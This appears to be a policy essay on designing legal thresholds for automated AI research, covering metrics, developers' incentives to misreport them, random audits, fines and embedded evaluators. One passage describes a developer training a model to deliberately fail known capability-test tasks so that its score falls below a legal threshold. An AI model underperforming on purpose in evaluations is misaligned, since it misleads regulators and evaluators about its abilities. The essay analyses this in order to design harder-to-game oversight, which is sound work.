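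Automating air-quality monitoring didn't end cheating, but blocking an air inlet is riskier than writing down a lower number. Officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors in 2016, and several later went to prison.

An AI developer's computing cluster already keeps comparable records. Its scheduling software logs which account started each job, how many chips the job used and for how long. Agent logs can record who gave the instruction, what the agent did and whether anyone approved it. A law could require the developer to send these records automatically to an auditor instead of preparing a quarterly summary. The auditor could collect both the records and the summaries for a few months, and a large gap between them would show how much the summaries had left out.

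Unlike air monitor readings, cluster logs need interpretation. A log can show that 2,000 chips ran for six hours, but not whether the job was research. Chan and colleagues suggest using AI classifiers to label jobs and agent conversations, but the developer would have a stake in how those classifiers worked.

Random checks could deal with much of this mislabelling. Suppose 10% of the jobs a developer labels as product work are research. An auditor who examined 200 of those jobs at random would expect to find about 20 and would almost certainly find at least one. If only 1% were mislabelled, the chance of finding none would be 13%. The sample should give more weight to large jobs, since one mislabelled training run can matter more than thousands of small experiments.

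The developer also owns the machines that write the logs. An examiner could detect missing jobs by comparing the logged total with the cluster's electricity use and chip purchases, but mislabeling a job would not change any of these figures. Automatic records would therefore help more with preventing misreporting than with deciding what counts as research.

### Measuring results instead

A regulator could avoid most of these problems by measuring how fast models improve, regardless of whether people or AI do the research. A developer that makes its model worse usually loses customers and slows its own research, so developers should be reluctant to lower outcome measures this way. The main drawback is that models can also improve quickly for reasons unrelated to automation.

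Computing efficiency is the yearly percentage reduction in the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. If a score that took 100 units of computing last year takes 50 this year, the reduction is 50%. Chan and colleagues point out that better data, better algorithms and larger training runs can all contribute to the reduction, and the figure doesn't distinguish between them.

The measured efficiency gain also depends on what the developer compares. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), the AI company Magic claims that its training method is more than 10 times as efficient as those of leading openly available models. It also says it matched one of them, DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, with about 50 times less computing. Both claims could be correct, and a developer trying to stay under a threshold could choose the comparison that gave the smaller gain.

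Outsiders have little chance of checking efficiency without company records. In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Outsiders had assumed far more. The FRONTIER Act would begin to apply at that same threshold. One larger model would bring a developer under the Act, but the margin for coverage is evidently smaller than it seemed.

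The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests into a single scale. Outsiders can test a released model, which makes the index harder to manipulate than a company's own scores.

Scores on the index have a margin of error. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, a score of 154, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. If the best score rose by 14 points a year, that range would cover about six months of progress, so whether the model had crossed a legal threshold within it would be open to dispute.

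### Who gets the credit for faster progress

Epoch AI also found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, when AI agents could do little research on their own. The speed-up roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) likewise found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. A law with a threshold slightly below a doubling in the rate of improvement would have applied in 2024 because of a new training method.

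The same dispute has returned over Anthropic's recent progress. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024) that OpenAI's scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If AI agents had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving about four times as fast as it originally did, but each company seems to have sped up only once. Anthropic may instead have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

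Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, instead thinks AI labour has already produced a speed-up of about twofold, though he accepts that reinforcement learning also made progress easier. The timing fits nostalgebraist's explanation well, but METR had access to internal evidence when it credited much of Anthropic's gain to AI. Most of that evidence is still secret, and outsiders can't settle the question from the scores.

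The size of the acceleration is uncertain too. METR's plot used Anthropic's own version of the index. The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the plot in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fitted a one-time jump with the first Mythos model, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. The two readings would have different legal consequences under a threshold of 2. The indices may also measure different things. Todd's best guess, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's index at the top of the scale. Coding is probably more relevant to automated research, but Anthropic, the developer, controls the index that emphasises it.

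### OpenAI's pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different outcome measure, pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record on this measure and argued that developers could use it to compare models and set shared safety standards.

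According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model with a loss of 0.91 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 40%, compared with about 47% at 0.76. That seems a small improvement for such a difference in ability, so small errors in measuring loss could matter a great deal.

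METR's analysis of the record covers 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, loss falls by 0.117 in nine months, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

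Automation could explain some of this, but so could ordinary research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. That would suddenly bend the curve without any help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss had barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's account of the stalled years but doesn't show what ended them.

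### Why loss is easier to shape than it looks

Loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to OpenAI on 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer called loss an excellent research tool but gave this as the first of three drawbacks to basing a limit on it (Kaplan, 2026). Figures reported by Faisal show the problem. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between about 0.902 and 0.904, yet scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit at 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

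A developer under a loss limit wants its loss to look high. Kaplan's next objection is that the developer could adjust its training to achieve this at almost no cost and without weakening the finished model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). For instance, it might save some of its code for a later stage of training. The loss on a sample of code would then look worse after pretraining, although the finished model would have learned from the same material. Outcome measures therefore resist this manipulation only if they capture what the finished model can do.

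A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic sells a competing product and prefers a different approach to pacing, but the model scores support the argument that loss misses a lot.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that among openly available models, ECI scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best scores, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for leading companies' models. If it does, a cap on loss could at most halve the pace of progress, and it might achieve less because developers would put more effort into the stages that the cap didn't cover.

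Loss and the index can also give conflicting evidence about whether progress has accelerated. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR proposed a hypothesis in a research note of 5 December for why OpenAI's loss departed from its earlier trend while the capability indices did not. Models may differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning before an answer.

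Companies can't yet compare their models' losses directly, because each uses its own data and units. Changing the tokenizer, the software that divides text into pieces, can also change the loss a single company reports. A regulator could require every developer to use the same hidden text and report loss per character, which would remove the tokenizer problem, but the regulator would still need access to the models.

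Access to internal models matters for every outcome measure. OpenAI chose to include an unreleased model in its record, which Cotra and colleagues left out of their trend, and Anthropic chose to include its most capable internal system, which is the lowest point on its curve. Epoch AI can't test models it can't access, so a developer could stay below a threshold on the public index by keeping its best model for its own research. Kaplan proposes placing outside auditors inside companies to verify such figures, and IFP wants developers to publish the gap between their internal and public models.

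At the same assumed pace of 14 points a year, a developer that kept a model to itself for six months would look about 7 points less capable on the public index than it was. If automation had doubled the developer's pace, the error would be about 14 points. The index would therefore be least accurate for the companies that a trigger is meant to catch.

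## Combining metrics and shaping the threshold

No single automation metric is both accurate and hard to manipulate, so a law would probably use several. Chan and colleagues recommend reading their metrics together, because each can make up for another's weaknesses. An analyst can weigh conflicting figures case by case, but a legal trigger needs a fixed rule for turning them into a yes or a no. That rule largely determines how hard it is for a developer to stay under the trigger, and how often the trigger applies to developers it shouldn't.

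### How many metrics must be over the line

Suppose a law sets thresholds for three metrics, and a developer exceeds all three. Lowering the metrics below their thresholds would cost it $50 million, $120 million and $300 million. If the obligations apply only when all three thresholds are exceeded, the developer needs to lower only the cheapest metric, for $50 million. If exceeding any two is enough, it must lower the two cheapest, for $170 million. If exceeding any one is enough, it must lower all three, for $470 million. If the obligations cost $400 million, as in the earlier example, and there is no penalty, the developer would avoid the trigger under the first two rules and accept the obligations under the third.

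The rules that are harder to avoid also produce more false positives. Suppose each of the three metrics wrongly puts a lightly automated developer over its threshold 10% of the time, and the errors are independent. A rule that requires all three metrics to be over their thresholds would wrongly apply to that developer 0.1% of the time (0.1³). A rule that requires at least two would wrongly apply 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³), and a rule that requires at least one would wrongly apply 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

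Metrics can also miss a heavily automated developer that isn't manipulating anything. The last column of the table assumes that each metric misses such a developer 20% of the time, again independently.

| Metrics that must be over | Cost of avoidance | False alarms, independent errors | False alarms, half of errors shared | Honest misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | $50 million | 0.1% | 5.0% | 48.8% |
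| Any two | $170 million | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10.4% |
| Any one | $470 million | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.8% |

Requiring any two looks like a decent compromise, but deterring this developer would still take an expected penalty of more than $230 million. The best choice also depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm rate of 27% might be tolerable if the developer only had to send the government a confidential report, but not if it had to stop a training run.

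Legislators have already used both extremes for computing thresholds, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing got cheaper, a developer could have exceeded 10²⁶ operations for less than $100 million and avoided coverage. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, but the European Commission can also designate an equally capable model below that line, so using less computing doesn't guarantee that a developer avoids the rules.

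### Errors and manoeuvres that go together

The errors of different metrics are unlikely to be independent. A big purchase of chips, for example, could push up every metric based on computing, even if people still did most of the research. The fourth column of the table shows what happens if half of each metric's false alarms come from a cause that affects all three at once. The all-three rule then misfires 5% of the time, instead of 0.1% with independent errors, while the any-one rule misfires less often. If the metrics shared all their errors, every rule would misfire 10% of the time, and the extra metrics would add nothing.

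A developer can also lower several metrics with one step. If the step that costs $120 million also lowers the metric that would cost $50 million to reduce separately, avoiding the any-two rule costs $120 million instead of $170 million. A law would therefore work better with metrics from separate sources, such as payroll, cluster logs and tests run by outsiders, than with three ratios from the same accounts.

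### How much weight each metric should get

A law could also combine the metrics into one weighted score. Suppose a score uses two metrics and a developer needs to lower it by 10 points. In the earlier model, shifting a figure by *s* points cost *ks*²/2. Let *k* be $2 million for the metric that is easy to shift and $18 million for the one that is hard to shift.

| Weight on easy metric | Weight on hard metric | Cheapest way to lower the score by 10 points |
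|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $100 million |
| 50% | 50% | $360 million |
| 0% | 100% | $900 million |
| 10% | 90% | $1,000 million |

With equal weights, the developer lowers the easy metric by 18 points and the hard one by only 2. The easy metric should still get a little weight. If it gets 10%, the plan that takes the least effort is to lower both metrics by 10 points, which takes more effort than lowering the hard one alone would if it made up the whole score.

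*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) also recommends giving manipulable data less weight, though its aim is accuracy. In the paper's model, a decision-maker sees a figure that mixes the truth with manipulation, and some people manipulate more easily than others. Giving the figure more weight encourages more manipulation, which makes the figure less informative.

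In their numerical example, the right weight would be 1 if nobody manipulated the figure. With manipulation, a weight of 1 would produce an average squared error of 1, no better than ignoring the figure. A decision-maker who keeps re-estimating the weight as people respond ends up at about 0.68, with an error of about 0.32. Committing to 0.59 reduces the error to about 0.29, because a small cut below 0.68 barely affects how well the decision-maker uses the data but noticeably reduces manipulation.

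The commitment is hard to keep because, once people have responded to a weight of 0.59, the best weight for the resulting data is about 0.74. An agency that could adjust the formula each year would be tempted to raise the weight. Writing the weights into the statute would remove that temptation.

Frankel and Kartik assume a linear rule and a decision-maker who cares only about accuracy. They note that their conclusion could reverse if the decision-maker also wanted to change the behaviour that produces the figure. Legislators who mainly want developers to return work to people might therefore choose a heavier weight and accept a less accurate measure.

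### Replacing the jump with a slope

In the earlier model, a company owed the whole $400 million as soon as it reached 50. A graded obligation could instead cost $10 million for each point above 50, up to 90. A company at 70 would then owe $200 million, and only companies at 90 or above would owe the full amount.

Understating by *s* points now saves $10 million × *s*. With *k* at $2 million, it costs $1 million × *s*². The company's net gain peaks at $25 million, when it understates by 5 points, saving $50 million at a cost of $25 million. A sixth point would save another $10 million but cost another $11 million. An expected penalty of $100 million is therefore more than enough to deter understating. The same penalty was too small at the notch, where understating by a few points could save the full $400 million.

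A tiered design falls between these two. The middle row below shows an example in which obligations rise by $100 million at each of 50, 60, 70 and 80.

| Design | Most that any company understates, without a penalty | Expected penalty that deters all understating |
|---|---|---|
| One jump of $400 million at 50 | 20 points | $400 million |
| Four jumps of $100 million | 10 points | $100 million |
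| $10 million a point from 50 to 90 | 5 points | $25 million |

These results assume that the expected penalty is the same for a small understatement as for a large one. If the penalty were $2 million a point instead, the company under the graded rule would still understate by 4 points. A company that finds a lawful way to lower its figure, and so faces no penalty, would lower it by the full 5 points. The regulator could add 5 back if every company did this, but companies differ in how easily they can shift their figures. One with a *k* of $1 million would understate by 10 points and one with a *k* of $5 million by only 2, so a company that reports 60 could have a true figure of 62 or 70. Reported figures lose accuracy in the same way in Frankel and Kartik's model.

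Some duties, such as hiring an outside assessor, either apply or don't, but others are easy to scale. Amodei has proposed a wait before a new model may help build the next one. That wait could last two days for each point above 50, which makes 20 days at 60 and 80 days at 90. Scaling is a poor choice if the danger jumps at a known level, because a company just past that level would have almost no duty.

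Tiers can also make later avoidance harder if the early duties produce information. Suppose companies that reach 50 must send their cluster logs to an auditor, and this makes their figures four times as hard to shift. Under the graded rule, they would understate by 1.25 points instead of 5. The Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed in 2024, used similar tiers for computing. It would have required registration and benchmark tests for smaller models, and a safety plan and a permit for larger ones.

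### Work that no metric captures

However well a law combines its metrics, they will miss some automated research. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) explains why this gap should affect how much depends on the metrics. Its example is paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests didn't measure.

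In their model, a risk-averse worker divides limited attention among several tasks, and an employer sees only noisy measures of the results. Paying more for one task draws attention away from the others. The harder those others are to measure, the weaker the incentive on the measurable task should be, and in some cases a fixed wage is best. Similarly, a trigger based on AI-written code could lead a developer to have people write more of the code and let agents choose the experiments. The metric would then fall even though AI had taken over the more important decisions.

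In AI law, the closest thing to a fixed wage is a duty that applies to every large developer, regardless of how much of its research it has automated. Keeping agent logs would be a sensible candidate. A developer can't escape such a duty by lowering an automation figure, but a company that has automated little bears the same burden as one that has automated nearly everything. The analogy with wages is imperfect because a teacher on a fixed salary may still teach well out of pride in the job, while a developer racing its rivals has little reason to limit automation voluntarily.

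Holmstrom and Milgrom also point out that when performance is hard to measure, employers often restrict what workers may do. A legislator could similarly forbid AI agents to start very large training runs without human approval, instead of trying to discourage the practice through incentives. The difficulty would then be checking that the approval is real.

### Drawing the line early

A regulator that knows roughly how far companies will understate can set the line lower to compensate. Suppose legislators think the serious risk begins at 70, and return to the single jump of $400 million with a *k* of $2 million and no penalty. If they put the line at 70, companies with true values up to 90 will report just under it. If they put it at 50, a company at 71 would have to understate by 21 points. That would cost $441 million, more than the $400 million it would save, so it accepts the obligations.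 A company at 65 can get under the line for $225 million, so it avoids them. Only companies above 70 end up with obligations, as the legislators intended.

The result is accurate but wasteful, since the company at 65 spends $225 million lowering its figure to get an exemption it was meant to have. It is also unfair to an honest company at 65, which is regulated because it reports its true figure.

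Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) derive this approach formally in *Test Design under Falsification*, using vehicle emissions tests as a leading example. The test is public, but a carmaker can secretly falsify the results at a cost. The best test sets a stricter standard than the regulator wants, and carmakers whose cars meet the regulator's real standard but not the test's falsify their results to pass. If falsification is cheap, the test must also approve some dirty cars at random, so that their makers don't bother to falsify. For example, if faking a pass costs 70% of what approval is worth, a 30% chance of approval without faking is just as attractive. Legislatures are unlikely to exempt dangerous AI developers at random, so only the stricter standard is of much use here.

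Their result assumes that the designer knows the cost of falsification, and that one large falsification costs no more than several small ones adding up to the same distance. The example above assumes rising costs instead, so their theorem doesn't cover it, though the same logic applies. They also find that if falsifying costs nothing, a test is useful only if it can detect the falsification. This is relevant to staff surveys, which cost almost nothing to falsify.

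Computing thresholds can include a margin for a related reason. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a "safety buffer" to allow for improvements made after training, which can be equivalent to increasing training compute 5 to 30 times. With a 30-fold buffer, a law aimed at models equivalent to 10²⁷ operations would need a threshold of about 3 × 10²⁵.

Computer scientists have studied the same problem for automated decisions such as spam filtering. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models a "Jury" that publishes a rule and a "Contestant" that changes its data if being accepted is worth the expense. For instance, if the rule favours school applicants with many books at home, parents can buy books and leave them unread. When the cost of each position doesn't depend on how someone reached it, a computer can efficiently find a near-optimal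 rule. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best rule in this case is always a threshold. For arbitrary costs, *Strategic Classification* proves that finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable in general.

Ignoring manipulation can ruin an otherwise good rule. In an experiment in *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021), accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people could respond to the rule, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods that anticipated the response recovered most of the loss on several datasets. But these methods learn from large numbers of cases, and there are only a handful of leading AI developers. A regulator would have to use audits and engineering knowledge to estimate how much it would cost developers to manipulate the metrics, and a mistaken estimate could put the threshold in the wrong place.

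### Random dates and hidden questions

The law in the earlier example applies when automated research uses more than 25% of a developer's computing in one measured week of the quarter. If its obligations cost $100 million a quarter and the developer knows which week will be measured, it gains from cutting back that week as long as the lost research is worth less than $100 million. If the regulator instead picks the week at random and reveals it afterwards, each week of cutting back lowers the developer's chance of owing the obligations by only 1 in 13. That reduction is worth about $7.7 million, so the developer has far less reason to cut back temporarily to avoid the law.

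A single random week is a harsh measure, though. A developer that is normally well under 25% but exceeds it in two busy weeks in a quarter would have a 15% chance of triggering the law. It would be fairer to use the quarterly average as the legal measure and to choose random dates for checking the records behind it.

A regulator could also choose the metric at random. Suppose it picks one of the three metrics from the first example after the developer has reported them all. Lowering any one metric saves the developer a third of $400 million on average, or $133 million, so it lowers the two cheaper ones and leaves the one that would cost $300 million to lower. It spends $170 million and still has a one in three chance of owing the obligations, whereas under the any-two rule the same spending would have avoided them for certain. However, false alarms rise from 2.8% to 10%, because the outcome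 again depends on a single metric.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, study this kind of uncertainty in pay. A worker has two tasks and knows which is easier. If the employer announces the pay formula, the worker concentrates too much on the easier task. If the employer chooses at random between two formulas that favour different tasks, a risk-averse worker balances the two tasks as insurance, but the employer must pay the worker for bearing the risk. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, is not risk-averse enough, or does work for which balance matters little. A very large developer may not be especially averse to a $400 million risk, so their result supports random metrics less strongly than the arithmetic above does.

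A developer that knows the tasks in a capability test can train a model to fail them while keeping its general research ability. If the tasks are hidden, the developer has to make the model worse at research in general, or teach it to recognise tests. Even a partial leak can undo this protection. If a model can solve 60% of the tasks in a large pool, and the developer learns a fifth of the tasks and trains the model to fail all of those, its expected score falls to 48%, which is below a threshold of 50%. The examiner would therefore need to retire questions often. It would also have to run the test itself, because a developer that can't see the questions could still lower the score by using a poor scaffold.

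The timing of several measurements can matter as much as their secrecy. *Multi-dimensional Test Design* (Qiu and Shan, 2025) describes a bank that buys liquid assets to pass a liquidity test, then sells them to pass a later test of its leverage. A developer could do something similar with its accounts. Suppose it spends $8 billion on research computing, including $2 billion for agents, and $2 billion on everything else in research. Recording $4 billion of training as product spending lowers its capital share from 80% to 67%, but raises the agents' share of research computing from 25% to 50%. If the regulator measures both shares on the same day, the developer must choose which one to lower. If it measures them in different months, the developer can move the training costs out of research for the first measurement and back in for the second, or the reverse.

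Whether same-day testing is best, however, depends on how candidates respond to the tests. Qiu and Shan assume that the tester's first priority is to avoid passing any unqualified candidate. If candidates only fake their results, the tests must be stricter than the true requirements, and testing in a fixed order then passes more qualified candidates. If candidates actually improve, same-day tests set at the true requirements work best. A regulator would therefore have to judge whether developers were more likely to relabel their work or to change it.

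How intensively a regulator should test may also depend on whether it can commit to future tests. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) models an employer testing a worker on probation who may be hiding a lack of ability. If the employer can't commit to future tests, the need to deter manipulation limits how intensively it can test. If it can commit, the best policy is to keep the test constant, even when the employer is nearly certain about the worker's ability. The model is far simpler than the relationship between a regulator and an AI company, but it is a reason for caution about easing scrutiny of a developer whose early results look good.

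### Entering quickly and leaving slowly

If a law uses a single threshold, a developer close to it could move in and out of the legal regime because of ordinary measurement error. Separate thresholds for entry and exit would prevent this. Suppose obligations begin at 50 and end only when the figure falls below 40. With a single threshold at 50, a company with a true value of 55 could end its obligations by understating its figure by 5 points, at a cost of $25 million a year. With the lower exit threshold, it would have to understate by 15 points, at a cost of $225 million a year.

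Averages of different lengths have a similar effect. Suppose a developer uses 60% of its computing for automated research for a year, then cuts this to 10%. If the threshold is 25%, the developer would leave the regime after 10 weeks under a 13-week average and after 37 weeks under a 52-week average. A law could use the short average for entry, to catch a sudden acceleration, and the long one for exit.

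But a slow exit gives developers a stronger reason to avoid entering. Suppose a company expects a true value of 72 this year and 45 next year. With a single line at 50, the obligations would cost it $400 million once, which is less than the $484 million it would cost to understate by 22 points, so it reports honestly. If the exit line is at 40, the obligations would apply in both years and cost $800 million, so understating is cheaper. A slow exit also reduces the reward for actually returning work to people. It therefore suits cheap duties, such as keeping records, better than expensive ones.

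A threshold can also move with the industry. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), by Cohere, an AI developer with an interest in the outcome, suggested covering the models that score highest on regularly updated benchmarks. This would keep a capability threshold current without new legislation, but it could work badly for self-reported automation. If four developers have automation figures of 40, 50, 60 and 70 and the law covers only the highest, the developer at 70 has a reason to report just under 60. The developer at 60 is then the highest and has a reason to report an even lower figure. All four could also become much more automated without the law covering any more of them.

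### Fairness and planning

Developers could reasonably object to random or secret elements. Two equally automated companies might have different duties because an inspection fell in a busy week for one of them. A court might be reluctant to uphold a large fine under a rule the company couldn't have known. Such elements would also make planning harder, since developers commit to large training runs months ahead. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* raises a similar concern about capability tests, because a developer can estimate training compute in advance but learns what a model can do only after building it.

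Much of this objection applies to secret rules and not to secret samples. Ederer and colleagues cite a proposal to make hospital assessments in England less predictable, which compared the assessments to exams where students know the syllabus but not the questions. A regulator of AI could likewise publish the law's metrics, thresholds, weights and consequences, and hide only the inspection dates and test tasks. Drawing the same dates and tasks for every developer would treat them more equally. The regulator could also publish an encrypted list of the dates and tasks beforehand and release the key afterwards, so that companies could check that nobody had changed the list to target them.

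Existing law tolerates some uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues mention the argument that tax rules are harder to game when their standards are vague. That argument is more persuasive when the consequence is an extra audit than when it is a heavy fine. Graded obligations also make uncertainty easier to accept, because a result three points higher than expected costs $30 million instead of possibly $400 million.

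The objection is much stronger against a secret formula. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defence, since information can leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its results. Leading AI developers have the staff to do this, and might need only a few rounds of decisions. Dates drawn at random each quarter don't have this weakness, because past dates don't help predict future ones. When a duty is as severe as halting a training run, a developer should be able to calculate from published rules whether its figures would trigger it.

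## Penalties, official discretion and the cost of compliance

Even with a well-chosen metric, a developer may gain from lowering its figure if the obligations are expensive enough. To deter this, legislators can raise the fines, make detection more likely, or let officials apply the obligations to a company regardless of the figure it reports. They can also make the obligations cheaper to meet, so that avoiding them saves less.

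### What the fines are worth

The U.S. House bill on AI incident reporting would let the Secretary of Commerce fine a developer up to $2 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A company that hid a reportable event for a year could owe up to $730 million. Suppose a future law used the same fine to enforce the obligations in the earlier example, which cost $400 million a year. Ignoring all other costs, a company would gain from breaking the law unless the chance of detection was at least 400/730, or about 55%. This percentage is the same for shorter violations, because the savings and the fine both build up daily.

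The state laws have much smaller fines. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026), the penalty section of the RAISE Act, allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows up to $1 million per violation. Neither makes each day a separate violation. Prosecutors could charge a company for several misleading documents, but fines for 12 violations would total at most $12 million in California and $34 million in New York.

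Both states originally planned larger fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026) reports that New York cut its two maximums from $10 million and $30 million. The lower fines may be enough to enforce these laws, since publishing a safety framework costs a large developer little, but they would be far too small to enforce a law that slowed the developer's research.

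The table compares the maximum fines with a gain of $400 million, for one violation that lasts a year.

| Rule | Maximum civil fine | Total over a year | Chance of detection needed to deter | Chance needed if the company must also make up the obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | Cannot deter | 99.8% |
| SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million | Cannot deter | 99.8% |
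| FRONTIER Act, ordinary duties (bill) | $1 million a day | $365 million | Cannot deter | 52% |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | $2 million a day | $730 million | 55% | 35% |
| FRONTIER Act, emergency orders (bill) | $10 million a day | $3.65 billion | 11% | 10% |

In the last column, a company the regulator catches pays the fine and must also carry out the obligations it skipped. It keeps the $400 million only if it escapes detection, so the chance of detection needed to deter it under the incident reporting bill falls to 400/(400 + 730), or 35%. Requiring late compliance works for duties such as hiring an outside assessor, but less well for a compulsory wait, because a company that skipped the wait has already used its head start.

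Actual fines may be well below the maximum, because the incident reporting bill directs the Secretary to consider the gravity of the violation, the company's culpability and any good-faith effort to comply. If the usual fine were half the maximum, or $365 million a year, it couldn't deter the company on its own even if detection were certain. A Senate bill reproduced by congress.wiki limits how low fines can go by setting a minimum of $1 million a day for breaking its rules on advanced AI systems.

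A law can also tie the fine to the size of the company. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue for providers of general-purpose models. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, which would deter a violation that gains the company $400 million if the chance of detection were at least 27%.

### Investors, reputation and personal liability

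A scandal could cost a developer much more than a fine. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* mentions lost goodwill among AI users as a risk of breaking SB 53. For a listed company worth $1 trillion, a 1% fall in the share price would erase $10 billion of market value. But the price might not fall much if investors thought the obligations would have slowed the company down. Customers and investors can't react to a violation that nobody discovers, so the risk to reputation raises the cost of being caught without making it more likely.

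Securities law has a similar limit. A false figure in a confidential filing doesn't mislead investors unless the company repeats the figure to them or tells them it complies with the law. Investors suing for fraud would also have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. A company that lawfully kept itself below the threshold could truthfully tell investors so.

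Personal liability may influence executives more than a fine that shareholders pay. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executives of listed American companies must certify their financial reports, and anyone who wilfully certifies a false one faces up to 20 years in prison. A law could require a similar certificate for automation figures. The FRONTIER Act allows prison terms of up to 10 years, but only for wilful violations of an emergency order.

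### Who might notice

Employees are often the first people outside management to learn of a violation. Suppose 80 people know that a developer is misreporting its figures, and each has a 1% chance of telling the authorities in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99⁸⁰, or about 55%. If only five people know, it is about 5%. Relabelling thousands of computing jobs by hand might require 80 people. AI agents could do the same work with hardly any people involved, so misreporting may become easier to keep secret as a company automates.

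SB 53 bans retaliation against "covered employees" who report violations of the law or specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, but the term includes only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who labels computing jobs probably doesn't qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects employees who report violations. Legislators removed contractors from SB 53's protections before passing it, which is unfortunate because developers could avoid a research automation trigger by outsourcing research.

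DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes an earlier federal draft that protected employees and independent contractors who reported violations of federal AI law. The newer FRONTIER Act, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the core of that draft, has no whistleblower section. Restoring those protections would help against misreporting but do less against lawful avoidance, because an employee who knows that the company has merged its work packages to lower its figure has no violation to report.

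Rewarding whistleblowers could help too. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. Under the same formula, a whistleblower would receive at least $73 million from a $730 million fine, but nothing from a single maximum fine under SB 53, which would not exceed the $1 million threshold.

Outside evaluators who work inside the companies can also raise the chance of detection. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to the evaluators' reports but can't veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research,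 Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

An evaluator who sees daily work could notice that engineers use a much better scaffold than the one in the official tests, or that agents are running projects the company reports as led by people. But six people can't follow the work of roughly 30,000 agents, the number Anthropic had in August. These arrangements are also voluntary, unlike bank examiners' legal right to be on site, so a developer with something to hide could narrow them or let them lapse.

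The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring licensed assessors for the largest developers. These assessors would have access to unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan, and could refer violations to the Attorney General. The developer would choose and hire its assessor, which might discourage tough findings, but the government could revoke the licence of an assessor that approved models with inadequate protection against catastrophic risks.

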